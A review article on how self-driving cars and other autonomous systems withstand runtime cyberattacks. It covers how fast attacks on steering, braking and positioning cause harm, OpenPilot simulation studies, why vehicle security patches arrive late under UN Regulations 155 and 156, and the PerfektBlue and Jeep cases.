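# Robustness of autonomous systems to unforeseen attacks at runtime: patching, stopping and the alternatives

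## Self-driving systems, unforeseen attacks and the case against patching and stopping

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, delivery drone or warehouse robot, that carries out a task in the physical world with little or no human intervention. Engineers class these machines as cyber-physical systems, meaning that computers, sensors and actuators (such as motors and brakes) form a loop that controls a physical process. Because of this loop, an attacker who breaks into a moving car, or merely feeds it a false position, can change where the car goes, whereas the main risk from a break-in to an office computer is stolen or destroyed data.

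The standard response to a flaw in an ordinary computer is to patch it, or to take the machine out of service until a patch exists. Several security researchers argue that neither suits a moving vehicle, because the patch arrives too late and switching the vehicle off may be more dangerous than letting it run. They conclude that the vehicle has to get through an attack on its own, even one its designers did not foresee. Whether they are right depends on how fast attacks do damage, how risky it is to stop, and how well onboard defences work.

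### The control loop and where attackers can enter

Cars, ground robots and drones share roughly the same architecture. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes it as a chain of modules. The sensors come first: cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), a satellite positioning receiver, and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation. Perception software turns their output into a list of nearby objects, while localisation software works out where the vehicle is. A prediction module estimates where other road users are heading, a planner chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The actuators carry out these commands, the sensors measure how the vehicle moved, and the loop starts again. On a small drone, the innermost part of this loop can run 400 times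 a second.

*Online Attack Recovery in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review by Burbano, Garg and colleagues of ways to keep such machines under control during an attack, reduces the control loop to three signals. The sensors report a measurement *y*, the controller computes a command *u*, and the actuator applies an action *v* to the vehicle. An attacker may block any of these signals or replace it with a false value. If *y* is false, the controller works correctly but uses a wrong measurement. If *u* is false, the measurement is correct but the command is not the one the designers intended. If *v* is false, the measurement and command are both correct, but the brakes, for example, do not follow the command.

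An attacker can falsify *y* without breaking into anything. False satellite signals can shift a car's estimate of its position, and altered road signs can cause its camera system to misread them. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) lists attacks that go through the software, by way of tampered machine-learning models, malicious code deep in the operating system, or compromised suppliers. It also lists the car's links to other vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud, through which an attacker can send false information or block true information. Inside the car, the control units communicate over a shared network, often of a type called CAN, which does not check who sent a message. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) points out that a forged message on this network can directly command steering, braking or acceleration, and that no later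 filter will smooth it out.

Fooling one component does not necessarily cause a crash. For example, false lidar returns can create a ghost car ahead, but to trigger hard braking directly, the ghost must seem very close, and Zhang and colleagues judge that hard to achieve within five metres of a modern sensor. A moving ghost at middle distance is more feasible. The tracking software follows it, the prediction module extends its motion into the car's path, and the planner brakes unnecessarily. Whether this works on a real car depends partly on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, because the camera may still show an empty road. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, the researchers who devised them had tested only four against fusion. The published results are therefore a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed on the road, and they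 probably overstate it.

### Three grades of unforeseen attack

A runtime attack acts on a system while it is operating, through its sensors, software, networks or actuators. It is unforeseen if its entry point, method or effect was missing from the designers' threat model, their account of who might attack, by what route and for what purpose. These are different gaps in the designers' knowledge, and treating them as the same makes defence look either hopeless or trivial.

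The mildest kind of unforeseen attack uses a new flaw to produce a familiar effect. Suppose an attacker finds an unknown bug in a braking computer and uses it to command an emergency stop. Unwanted braking was already a known risk, so a monitor that checks each brake command against the car's speed and surroundings can block this one without any knowledge of the bug.

A new method of attack is harder to deal with. Sound at certain frequencies makes some gyroscopes report a rotation that is not happening, which presumably few designers had considered before researchers demonstrated it. An attack on one sensor can also affect another. Cars use their satellite position to correct lidar data for their own movement, so a false position can distort the lidar picture without any interference with the lidar itself. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this attack is practical, since the attacker would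 need to know what the victim's lidar is detecting. A defence that looks for the signatures of known attacks does not help against new methods, but one that compares sensor readings with the vehicle's expected movement may still work, because the reading is false however the attacker produced it. Tsai and colleagues favour such anomaly detection for this reason. It learns a model of normal driving and raises an alarm when behaviour departs from the model by more than a set threshold. They add that an inaccurate model leads to both missed attacks and false alarms.

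Some attacks have effects that nobody modelled. Zhang and colleagues describe work in which ordinary objects, placed at particular spots, made planning software brake or take a detour without good reason. In a case like that, every sensor reading can be accurate and every command can be within the vehicle's physical limits, so a check for false measurements detects nothing. A rule about outcomes, such as when a car may stop in a live lane, might help, but someone has to think of the outcome before writing the rule.

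The grade of an attack therefore determines which defences could work. A patch removes one known flaw, while a check on physical effects covers unknown flaws and many unknown methods. Against an unmodelled effect, there may be little defence except general caution, such as lower speeds and larger gaps. An attack's grade also changes over time. Once researchers publish the attack, it is a known problem for the next car but remains an unforeseen one for cars already on the road.

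### Suri's argument from assumptions

In *TAS-S video*, a recorded talk, the Lancaster University computer scientist Neeraj Suri gives a general reason to expect gaps in any threat model. A security guarantee is conditional. If only certain things can go wrong, and if the system matches a given model, then some property holds, for example that nobody can alter a message unnoticed. Even if the proof is flawless, the owner of a car gets that property only if the assumptions and the model are true of the actual vehicle, its surroundings and the people attacking it. The attacker "really doesn't care one bit about what your assumptions and models are", and a clearly stated assumption shows an attacker what to break. Suri thinks that such guarantees work well in structured settings, but that autonomous systems operate in unstructured ones. According to Suri, engineers can currently offer only expensive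 solutions for one mission at a time.

*Security-by-design Securing a compromised system* (Rashid, Belguith, Suri and colleagues, 2025) argues that some part of any large system will be compromised at any given time. Attackers change their methods quickly, while large systems take years and large sums to change, and many of their parts belong to outside suppliers. The task, according to the paper, is to keep the system running within safe bounds regardless. It adds that nobody can shut down a whole transport network just because one traffic signal is compromised. This is true of networks, but the argument is weaker for a single car, which can often pull over.

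The argument's logic is sound, but it applies to every defence, including the ones its proponents prefer. A controller that takes over during an attack relies on a model of the vehicle's physics and at least some trustworthy information. Burbano and colleagues find that most recovery methods with mathematical guarantees assume linear dynamics (the vehicle's response is proportional to its inputs), which real vehicles only approximate. It is therefore more useful to compare defences by how hard their assumptions would be for an attacker to break. It is much safer to assume that a car cannot move sideways at 50 metres per second than that its software contains no exploitable bug.

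Suri gave the talk for TAS-S, a research programme on the security of autonomous systems that Lancaster and Cranfield universities ran from November 2020 to October 2024. According to Lancaster University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Security Node*, the programme was founded because existing approaches assume fixed architectures and threats. TAS-S's *Research Strand 2* adds that changing missions and unreliable network connections complicate traditional monitoring and patching. TAS-S aimed to replace one-off solutions with a general framework. The final report, TAS-S (2024), counts 62 publications and describes a formal way to specify a vehicle's behaviour and the threats to it, camera-based navigation for places without satellite signals, and a method for detecting manipulated images, which the team tried out on a runway landing system. These look like useful parts of a general framework,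 but not yet a complete one. SCULI, the programme that funded the paper by Rashid and colleagues, still lists runtime assurance without a complete specification of the system or its threats among the advances it needs.

### Static and reactive are different faults

Critics of current practice tend to call it "static and reactive". These are separate faults, and a defence can have one without the other. A static defence is fixed before deployment and does not change during operation. A reactive defence begins only after someone or something has noticed an attack or flaw. Burbano and colleagues define its opposite, a proactive defence, as one that is always active, whether or not there is an attack.

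| | Always active | Starts after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before deployment | A hard limit on steering angle at speed | A preset switch to a backup controller |
| Changes during operation | Regular reshuffling of software and network settings | A landing site chosen on the spot for a drone under attack |

Tsai and colleagues propose the reshuffling, hoping to deny attackers a predictable target. The improvised landing comes from Cardenas (2024), in *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan*, a submission to the US government. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023), in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, similarly distinguish an automated response, which runs the same program at every alarm, from an autonomous one, which the system works out for itself. Patching changes the vehicle, but late, so it is reactive but not static.

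Static, reactive and proactive defences have different weaknesses, so they need different fixes. A static defence may guard against the wrong thing, which a faster alarm would not fix. A reactive defence may start too late, and making it more sophisticated can slow it down. A proactive defence avoids the delay but reduces performance even when there is no attack. For example, a car with permanently limited steering responds less well in ordinary driving.

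### Incident response, safety and liveness

After a break-in on an office network, analysts collect logs, look for the cause, contain the intruder, close the hole and rebuild the affected machines. Burbano and colleagues say this takes hours or even days, and that a vehicle under attack may crash or run over a pedestrian in the meantime. The car industry's equivalent is the vehicle security operations centre, where staff handle incident reports from many vehicles. Hamad and Steinhorst doubt that such centres can respond in near real time. The centres need a stable connection, which the attack itself may have cut, and a remedy sometimes takes days or weeks even for a critical component. A self-driving car also contains 70 to 100 control units and over 100 million lines of code from many companies, so it may not be obvious which company caused the problem or which should fix it.

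These arguments rest on orders of magnitude, and neither paper measures how long an attack takes compared with a response. The gap is so wide for a forged brake command that the missing measurement hardly matters, but the comparison is less clear for an attack that must nudge a position estimate repeatedly before the car leaves its lane. Both papers call for onboard response in addition to remote response by analysts.

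Two terms from computer science help in deciding what the car should do while it waits. Safety means that nothing harmful happens, and liveness means that the task still gets done. Burbano and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches its destination after running over a pedestrian, which is liveness without safety. A car that never leaves the garage has safety without liveness. Stopping gives up liveness to preserve safety, which makes sense in a car park but is doubtful in a fast lane. In Lancaster University's *Lancaster’s Security Institute to lead £3M research node*, Suri imagines a driverless car that runs a red light in rush hour because someone has jammed its satellite signal. People still expect the car to protect its occupants and do as little damage as possible around it, and it is not obvious that stopping in the middle of the junction would achieve this. Burbano and colleagues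 think that recovery should provide both safety and liveness, but only one of the 14 methods they tabulate addresses both.

### The argument as a set of premises

The case against relying on patches and stops comes to this:

1. Harm comes fast: an attack on a moving vehicle can do damage before anyone outside can respond.
2. Patches come late: vehicles keep running with a flaw long after someone has found it.
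3. Stopping can be unsafe, for the occupants or for others.
4. Designers cannot list all attacks in advance.
5. So the machine must withstand attacks by itself, including unforeseen ones.

The speed of harm can be measured as the time from the start of an attack until damage is unavoidable, and compared with the time needed to detect the attack and regain control. If most realistic attacks took minutes, a remote operator might be enough. The delay in patching runs from the discovery of a flaw to the day the last affected vehicle has the fix. The evidence against stopping would be incidents in which a halted vehicle caused harm or blocked others. It would also matter how often vehicles stop without consequence, because a few bad stops would not show that stopping is the wrong default.

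The premise about listing attacks is harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues identified 12 overlooked attack routes, all of which exploit the way one module feeds another, and demonstrated several. This is evidence that designers' lists are incomplete. But they found the 12 by systematically mapping how errors pass between modules, which suggests that designers could make much longer lists. The answer depends on whether new attacks keep producing new effects or only produce old effects in new ways. If the effects stay the same, designers could plan for them without listing the methods.

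Even if all four premises hold, they show that a car needs to withstand unforeseen attacks, not that it can. Testing whether it can takes experiments that expose an onboard defence to an attack its builders did not tune it for, and some researchers in the field are cautious about how those would go. Cardenas concedes that current recovery methods depend on safe states chosen in advance, and fail if the chosen place is not safe at the time. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers, call poor adaptability to novel attacks a recurring limitation of existing defences. A weaker conclusion is that the car needs only to hold out until a human operator can respond, without defeating the attack. Some of the methods that Burbano and colleagues review are meant to work only for that limited time.

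## How long a vehicle has before an attack causes harm

Whether an attack does harm too fast for a given defence depends on an inequality. The defence works only if

*time to detect + time to diagnose + time to regain control < time to harm*

Diagnosis means working out which parts of the vehicle the attacker has affected. The three terms on the left add up to the response time. The time to harm ends when the damage becomes unavoidable, which is before the crash itself. For example, a car two metres from a wall at motorway speed can no longer stop in time.

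Car engineers apply a similar inequality to ordinary faults. Under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for electrical and electronic safety, the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be shorter than the "fault tolerant time interval" (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). That interval runs from the fault to the hazardous event. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) checked a BMW design with two driving channels, one of which takes over if the other fails. The design allows 200 milliseconds to activate the backup.

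An electronic unit that breaks down usually reports an error or goes silent, so the other units can identify and drop it, but a compromised unit may keep sending plausible values. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) points out that an alarm alone is therefore not enough for recovery. The vehicle must also identify which components are corrupt and since when, because it cannot rely on data they recorded after that moment. According to the same paper, researchers have so far neglected this step.

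### What sets the time to harm

The right-hand side of the inequality, the time before an attack causes harm, depends on the vehicle's physics. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) treats it as the resilience of the physical system, which depends on the system's current state and dynamics. For a road vehicle, what matters most is how much free space it has, how fast it is using up that space, how hard the attacker can make it accelerate, and how hard it can accelerate in the opposite direction.

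Suppose a car follows another at the same speed, with a gap *d* between them, and a false command makes it accelerate at *a*. After a time *t* it has used up ½*at*² of the gap and is closing at a speed of *at*. Because of its inertia, it needs a further (*at*)²/2*b* to lose that speed, where *b* is the braking it can manage. Setting the sum equal to *d* gives the last moment at which braking still helps:

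*t* = √(2*d*/*a* × *b*/(*a* + *b*))

At 108 km/h, a one-second gap is 30 metres. If an attack makes the following car accelerate at 2 m/s², it hits the car ahead after 5.5 seconds. To avoid the collision, it must start braking within 4.9 seconds if it can brake at 8 m/s², or within 3.9 seconds if the road is so slippery that it can brake at only 2 m/s². Doubling the gap lengthens all these times by only about 40%. A car that is already closing on the one ahead when the attack starts has less time.

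Caps on acceleration, braking and steering slow an attack down, provided the attacker cannot get around them. OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that owners add to ordinary cars to control speed and steering while they supervise. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenPilot caps acceleration at 2 m/s² and braking at 3.5 m/s². OpenPilot's designers also intended a faulty steering command to take at least a second to push the car over a lane line. But if the actuators themselves are slow to respond, they also delay the vehicle's recovery.

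In an industrial control example from *RISK* (Abbas, Wang and Xu, 2026), that delay let a water tank overflow during a test. The tank holds 100 units and sounds an alarm at 90, but the attack made the level rise so quickly near the alarm point that it had reached 96 by the time the response began. The operator correctly shut the inlet valve, but the valve took three seconds to close while the water rose by 1.5 units a second. Abbas and colleagues call such cases "too late to recover". Of the attacks that two existing detectors caught on their testbeds, 72% and 80% were already past that point. These results show that an alarm can come before the damage and still be too late to prevent it, though the shares are probably so high because the project searches for this kind of failure.

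### A car leaving its lane

A car has much less room sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.9 metres on each side. If a false steering command causes a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the car reaches the line after √(2 × 0.9/1), or about 1.3 seconds. At 3 m/s² it takes under 0.8 seconds. The car must start correcting earlier than this to stay inside the line. If it can steer back at 3 m/s², the formula above gives deadlines of about 1.2 and 0.55 seconds, respectively.

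At higher forward speed, a given steering angle produces more sideways acceleration, so the car leaves its lane sooner. If the tyres do not slip, the car follows the same curve at any speed and leaves the lane after the same length of road, so doubling the speed halves the time this takes.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review research on how quickly human drivers take over from an automated car. They define takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier meta-analysis that they cite found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. Even the 1.14-second average only just meets the deadline for the gentle swerve and misses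 the one for the sharp swerve, and a minority of drivers take much longer.

Takeover time covers only part of the response. It starts with the takeover request, so it leaves out the time needed to detect the problem. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests, with no attacker involved, in which two cars drifted out of their lanes. Their takeover requests came on average only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before departure. Takeover time also ends too early, because a driver who has touched the brake has not yet regained control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 6,206 takeovers on ordinary roads. When the car was closing on the one ahead as the assistance switched off, the conflict took a median of 2.1 seconds to end. In takeovers that involved braking, the average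 time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

Wang and Zhou also found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act while the assistance was still on. Takeover time may therefore overstate the delay for attentive drivers, who do not wait for a request. In a car with nobody at the wheel, the relevant delay is the machine's. BMW's 200 milliseconds would fit within the 0.55-second deadline and leave about a third of a second to notice and diagnose the attack.

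### Experiments with OpenPilot

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues connected OpenPilot to a driving simulator and falsified OpenPilot's commands to the throttle, brakes and steering. The car approached a slower vehicle at 97 km/h, and the attack began when traffic conditions made the false command dangerous. A simulated driver intervened 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible anomaly. The researchers counted a hazard when the car left its lane, came too close to the vehicle ahead or stopped for no reason. They ran 1,440 simulations with strong false commands and another 1,440 with weaker ones chosen to escape notice, 240 for each type of attack.

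| False command | Strong: average time to hazard | Strong: hazards the driver prevented | Weaker: average time to hazard | Weaker: hazards the driver prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 3.3 s | 200 | 5.0 s | 1 |
| Braking | 2.6 s | 141 | 2.8 s | 0 |
| Steering left | 1.1 s | 0 | 1.3 s | 0 |
| Steering right | 1.6 s | 0 | 1.4 s | 0 |
| Acceleration and steering | 1.5 s | 0 | 1.5 s | 0 |
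| Braking and steering | 2.6 s | 170 | 2.8 s | 0 |

The steering attacks took about as long to cause harm as the calculation for the gentle swerve suggests, and the driver was too late every time. The driver did much better against strong acceleration, but the emergency braking created 160 new hazards, for example by leaving the car stopped in its lane.

The weaker acceleration attack took five seconds to cause a hazard, twice the driver's reaction time, but the driver prevented only one hazard. The software raised an alert in only four of the 1,440 simulations with weaker commands, so the driver usually had nothing to react to. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) had found something similar when testing OpenPilot with random faults. Alerts came 2.71 to 6.08 seconds before the hazard on average, enough time for most drivers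 to react, but there was no alert in almost 30.5% of hazardous cases.

However, the simulated driver reacted to sudden braking, acceleration or steering and to speeding, but not to the vehicle ahead getting closer. A real driver looking through the windscreen would probably have stopped some of the slower attacks. The simulation also left out automatic emergency braking.

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the camera image so that OpenPilot misjudged the distance to the vehicle ahead. The car started 75 metres behind that vehicle, travelling at 97 km/h. With no safety intervention, all 1,000 simulations ended in a collision. The team then added a simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds, limits on commands, and emergency braking that used a separate camera the attack didn't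 affect. Together these prevented 51.3% of the collisions. When the emergency braking relied on the falsified camera or was switched off, the figure fell to 17.4%.

When the emergency braking had its own camera, it activated in every simulation, but too late in almost half of them. The researchers thought the gradual approach had delayed the braking. Forcing the car to accelerate as hard as possible led to a faster crash but was far more conspicuous. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a fast attack and one that is hard to detect.

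The same team tried the attack on a real Lexus, which approached a mock-up of a car at a set speed of 45 km/h and hit it even though emergency braking had activated. The collision came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds after the warning, less than the 2.5 seconds the researchers assume an average driver needs to react. These times exclude how long the attack had been running before the warning, which an attentive driver could also have used. The simulated results depend heavily on how small a change to the displayed image the driver notices. By default, the driver reacted when changes averaged 15%, and 82.6% of attacks succeeded without working emergency braking. With a threshold of 1%, 20.4% succeeded, and with 0.5%, none did.

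*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer version of OpenPilot in 360 simulations for each set of defences. The simulations imitated the effect of adversarial patches, which are printed or projected patterns that mislead camera software, by falsifying data on the distance to the vehicle ahead, the curve the car should follow, or both. Without defences, every simulation ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that each defence prevented.

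| Defence | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone (2.5 s reaction) | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency braking with falsified data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| Machine-learning controller | 33% | 40% | 23% |

Independent emergency braking prevented all forward collisions in this test, a much better result than the 51.3% above. The difference may come from the attacks, since Zhou, Chen and colleagues used attacks that adapted during the approach, whereas Chen and colleagues inserted fixed errors. Emergency braking helped against false curves mostly by accident, when the car also sped towards the vehicle ahead and the braking stopped it before it could leave the lane. When distances and curves were both false, a driver with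 automatic braking did worse than a driver alone, because the braking overrode the driver's actions. The machine-learning controller prevented nearly all forward collisions from false distances but steered many cars out of their lanes.

Chen and colleagues report what they call mitigation time, rather than the time from an attack's onset to an accident. It averaged about 3.3 seconds for independent emergency braking against false distances and 0.9 seconds for the driver's steering against false curves. They attribute the remaining accidents to the short mitigation time for steering and the driver's delay in reacting. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of the false-curve accidents, compared with 48.3% at 2.5 seconds and 40% at 3.5 seconds. A combination of defences that prevented 47% of these accidents prevented only 18% when road friction was reduced by three-quarters, as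 on ice.

These percentages are rough because each comes from about 120 simulations. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 simulations without any attack, ten of them in a scenario where the vehicle ahead braked abruptly, so the attacks may not have caused all the crashes. But the difference between steering and speed attacks appears in both Chen and colleagues' results and the 2022 experiment, and it is expected from simple mechanics. A defence against false steering usually has to act within about a second, so in practice it has to be automatic. A driver or an independent brake often has time to counter false acceleration if the attack is detected.

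### A slow attack

False satellite signals can work much more slowly. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied the localisation software of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, which combines satellite positions with lidar and inertial measurements. They applied false positions to sensor recordings from real drives. With up to two minutes and the best settings for each recording, the attack shifted the estimated position far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts. Successful attempts took just under 30 seconds on average.

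A vehicle had to shift about 0.9 metres to leave a local road, the same margin as in the lane example. A false steering command uses up that margin in about a second, while the slow attack takes roughly 30 times as long. That is ample time for onboard software to compare sensor readings, and probably enough for an alert driver, perhaps even a remote one, to react.

The standard deviation was around 25 seconds, so some attacks succeeded much sooner than the 30-second average. The error grew exponentially once the software began to rely on the false position more than on its other sensors. If an error doubled every second, it would grow from 0.3 metres, roughly where the car touches the line on a local road, to 0.9 metres in 1.6 seconds. A driver who reacts only when the car visibly strays may therefore have little more time than in a steering attack. To use the full 30 seconds, a detector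 has to detect the discrepancy while it is still small, and attackers can shape their signals to make that hard.

However, when Shen and colleagues calculated the strongest possible effect of false signals at different points in one recording, 71% of the results were shifts of less than half a metre. The attack needed so long because it had to coincide with a period when the software rated its other measurements as uncertain.

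### One vehicle and a whole fleet

So far this section has considered the time from the onset of an attack to harm in one vehicle. A separate measure is the time from the first attack to its spread across all vehicles with the same weakness. Discussions of patching, including those by Burbano and colleagues and by Hamad and Steinhorst, tend to mix the two by comparing slow remedies with fast crashes. Patching is indeed too slow to save a car that is already swerving. It can only be fast enough to protect cars that the attacker has not reached yet, which is the purpose of a patch.

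How much of a fleet an attack reaches before a patch does depends on the type of attack. Zhou, Chen and colleagues distinguish malicious software, which can affect a whole fleet, from wireless and physical attacks, which affect one vehicle at a time. Suppose an attacker has to tail each car for a couple of minutes, as in the satellite attack, and attacks 20 cars a day. If a patch takes 30 days to reach a fleet of 100,000, the attacker will have reached 600 cars, or 0.6% of the fleet. The patch would still arrive in time for nearly all the others.

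Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues note that malicious software delivered through a compromised update could activate on many cars running the same system. If it activates on all of them at once, the rest of the fleet has no more time than the first car, and a patch helps only if someone finds the problem beforehand. If each copy waits for a dangerous traffic situation, as the attack in their experiment did, the first crashes might serve as a warning to the rest of the fleet. But such situations are common on busy roads, so the warning might come only hours before other cars crash. Zhou, Chen and colleagues add that an attacker with this kind of access could also prevent later patches from taking effect.

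## Why security patches reach vehicles late

A patch protects the vehicles that an attacker has not reached yet, so its value depends on how soon every vehicle with the flaw receives it. In the car industry, this takes many steps. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it to the company that wrote the software, which is often a supplier rather than the carmaker. The supplier writes a fix. The carmaker builds the fix into its own software and tests it again, and sometimes a government authority has to approve the change. Finally, the carmaker delivers the update over the air or through a garage, and the owner agrees to the installation.

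### What sets the length of each stage

Finding a flaw can take years, because someone has to look for it. Reporting it is quick if the finder knows who wrote the software, but the company named on a car component may have bought the software elsewhere.

How long a supplier takes to fix a flaw depends on how difficult the flaw is and how much the supplier cares about it. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings on to manufacturers and publishes the dates of its cases. Its advisory on the Sony XAV-9500ES (2026), an in-car media unit, shows 132 days between the report to Sony and the publication of the flaw, by which time Sony had issued an update. In the initiative's advisory on the Harman Becker MGU21 (2025), the manufacturer acknowledged the report within a day, in June 2024, but replied in October that a third party would not fix the behaviour. The initiative published the flaw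 in April 2025 without a patch. An attacker could use it only to make the unit stop working, which may explain the lack of urgency.

Integration takes longest when a carmaker has used the same component in many models and years, since each may run a different version. The amount of re-testing depends on what the software does. A change to the radio may need little testing beyond the radio, but a change to the braking software can affect other control units, so engineers may have to repeat tests on the whole vehicle. Approval adds time only for some updates. Delivery and installation times depend on whether the car can receive updates remotely and how promptly its owner acts.

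### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Two UN regulations govern much of this process in countries that apply them, including Japan and the members of the European Union. The regulations rely on type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle design before the carmaker may sell it. The United States does not use type approval.

The first regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), deals with security. Carmakers must continually monitor their vehicles, including those already on the road, for attacks and new flaws, and report the results to the authority at least once a year. This duty lasts until the last vehicle of the type has gone out of use. If a flaw requires a response, the carmaker must mitigate it "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. Mitigation means any measure that reduces risk, so it could include switching off a vulnerable function as well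 as patching it. The vehicle itself must also have measures to detect and prevent attacks.

These duties fall on the carmaker. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority, states in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, and that they must pass security requirements on to their suppliers. A supplier that is slow to fix a flaw is therefore accountable to its customers, under whatever terms their contracts set.

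The second regulation, UN Regulation No. 156, covers updates. Before issuing one, a carmaker must check that it is compatible with the last known hardware and software of the target vehicles. The carmaker must also check which other systems depend on the changed one, whether earlier test results still apply, and whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If the update does affect something approved, the authority can accept the change under the existing approval or ask for another test report. In both regulations, the paragraphs on modified vehicles set no deadline for the authority's answer.

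*UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021), a presentation by a Stellantis regulation expert, describes the steps for an update that affects compliance with the UN rules on steering. The carmaker gives the new software its own identification number and applies for an extension of the steering approval. Once it has the extension, it tells the authorities that cars already on the road may receive the software. It updates the cars only after that, and inspectors can later check the number during periodic inspections.

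Many updates do not go to the authority, because the carmaker can decide that they do not need to. The authority later reviews a sample of these decisions. A carmaker could probably release a fix for a Bluetooth radio this way, but perhaps not a substantial change to the steering software, so the patches that matter most for driving are likely to take the longest.

Regulation 156 also limits when a car can install an update over the air. The car needs enough power to finish, and it must be able to restore the old version or reach a safe state if the update fails. If installation while driving might be unsafe, the carmaker must ensure that nobody can drive the car during installation. Some updates have to wait for a skilled person, for example to recalibrate a sensor. These rules delay patches, but a faulty brake update could endanger more people than the flaw it was supposed to fix.

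In the EU, Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to newly registered vehicles since July 2024, according to Zastrow. The Vehicle Certification Agency lists dates for Regulation 156 from July 2022 to July 2029. Many cars on the road are older than these rules.

### PerfektBlue

PerfektBlue is the security firm PCA Cyber Security's name for four flaws in Bluetooth software from the supplier OpenSynergy. Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen, Skoda and a fourth carmaker, which PCA has not named, used this software in their infotainment units, the computers that run a car's screen, music and phone connection. The dates come from Security Affairs' *PerfektBlue Bluetooth attack allows hacking infotainment systems of Mercedes, Volkswagen, and Skoda*, OpenSynergy's *PerfektBlue* (2025), heise online's *PerfektBlue* and CyberScoop's *Researchers identify critical vulnerabilities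 in automotive Bluetooth systems*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | PCA reports the flaws to OpenSynergy |
| 15 July 2024 | OpenSynergy confirms them and starts work on patches |
| September 2024 | OpenSynergy supplies patches to its customers |
| November 2024 | Security researchers contact Mercedes-Benz |
| Early June 2025 | PCA confirms that several models from an unnamed carmaker have the flaws, and informs the carmaker |
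| Later in June 2025 | At least one carmaker still has no patches |
| July 2025 | PCA publishes the flaws |

OpenSynergy needed about four months to produce the patches, and spent the first two confirming the flaws. Nine months later, at least one carmaker had not received them. The longest delay after the flaws were reported therefore came from passing finished patches from one company to another, which is not technically hard. CyberScoop attributes this delay to the complexity of automotive supply chains. A carmaker that buys its infotainment unit from one company, which bought the Bluetooth software from another, may not know that it is affected.

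Finding the flaws probably took even longer. PCA demonstrated the attack on firmware (the software built into a device) versions dating from 2020 to 2023, so some cars may have had the flaws for about four years before anyone reported them, a period that faster patching would not have shortened.

Even after a carmaker releases an update, owners have to install it. According to heise online, they usually have to accept it first, and over-the-air updates depend on a contract that is often time-limited. Owners without over-the-air updates need a garage appointment or a USB stick.

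PerfektBlue is weak evidence that slow patching endangers people on the road. The flaws were in infotainment units, where an attacker could track the car's location, record sound or copy contacts. The attacker would have needed further weaknesses in the car's internal network to reach the steering or brakes. The attacker also had to be within Bluetooth range, which Volkswagen put at five to seven metres, and the affected carmakers required a pairing that the victim would normally have to approve. Volkswagen said that it knew of no abuse of the flaws and that an attacker could not affect driving functions. heise online questions the claim about driving functions, because many known attacks on cars started in the infotainment system, but considers a successful attack quite unlikely.

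### The Jeep recall and temporary filters

In the best-known attack of this kind, revealed in July 2015, two researchers took control of a moving Jeep Cherokee over the internet. *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking* (Krisher, 2015) reports that they got in through the radio. Unlike PerfektBlue, this attack reached the driving functions, and the researchers could turn off the engine on the road. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. The company's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, describes the flaw as a safety defect that could distract the driver and cause a crash without warning.

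The recall came three days after the demonstration, but the patch already existed. According to Tom's Guide's *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Cars for Remote-Hack Fix*, the company had offered the update before the researchers went public, but had not publicised the flaw or the patch, so owners had little reason to install it. The recall also did not cover every vulnerable vehicle. More than a month later, Fortune (2015) reported that the company was recalling another 7,810 vehicles to protect their radios against hacking.

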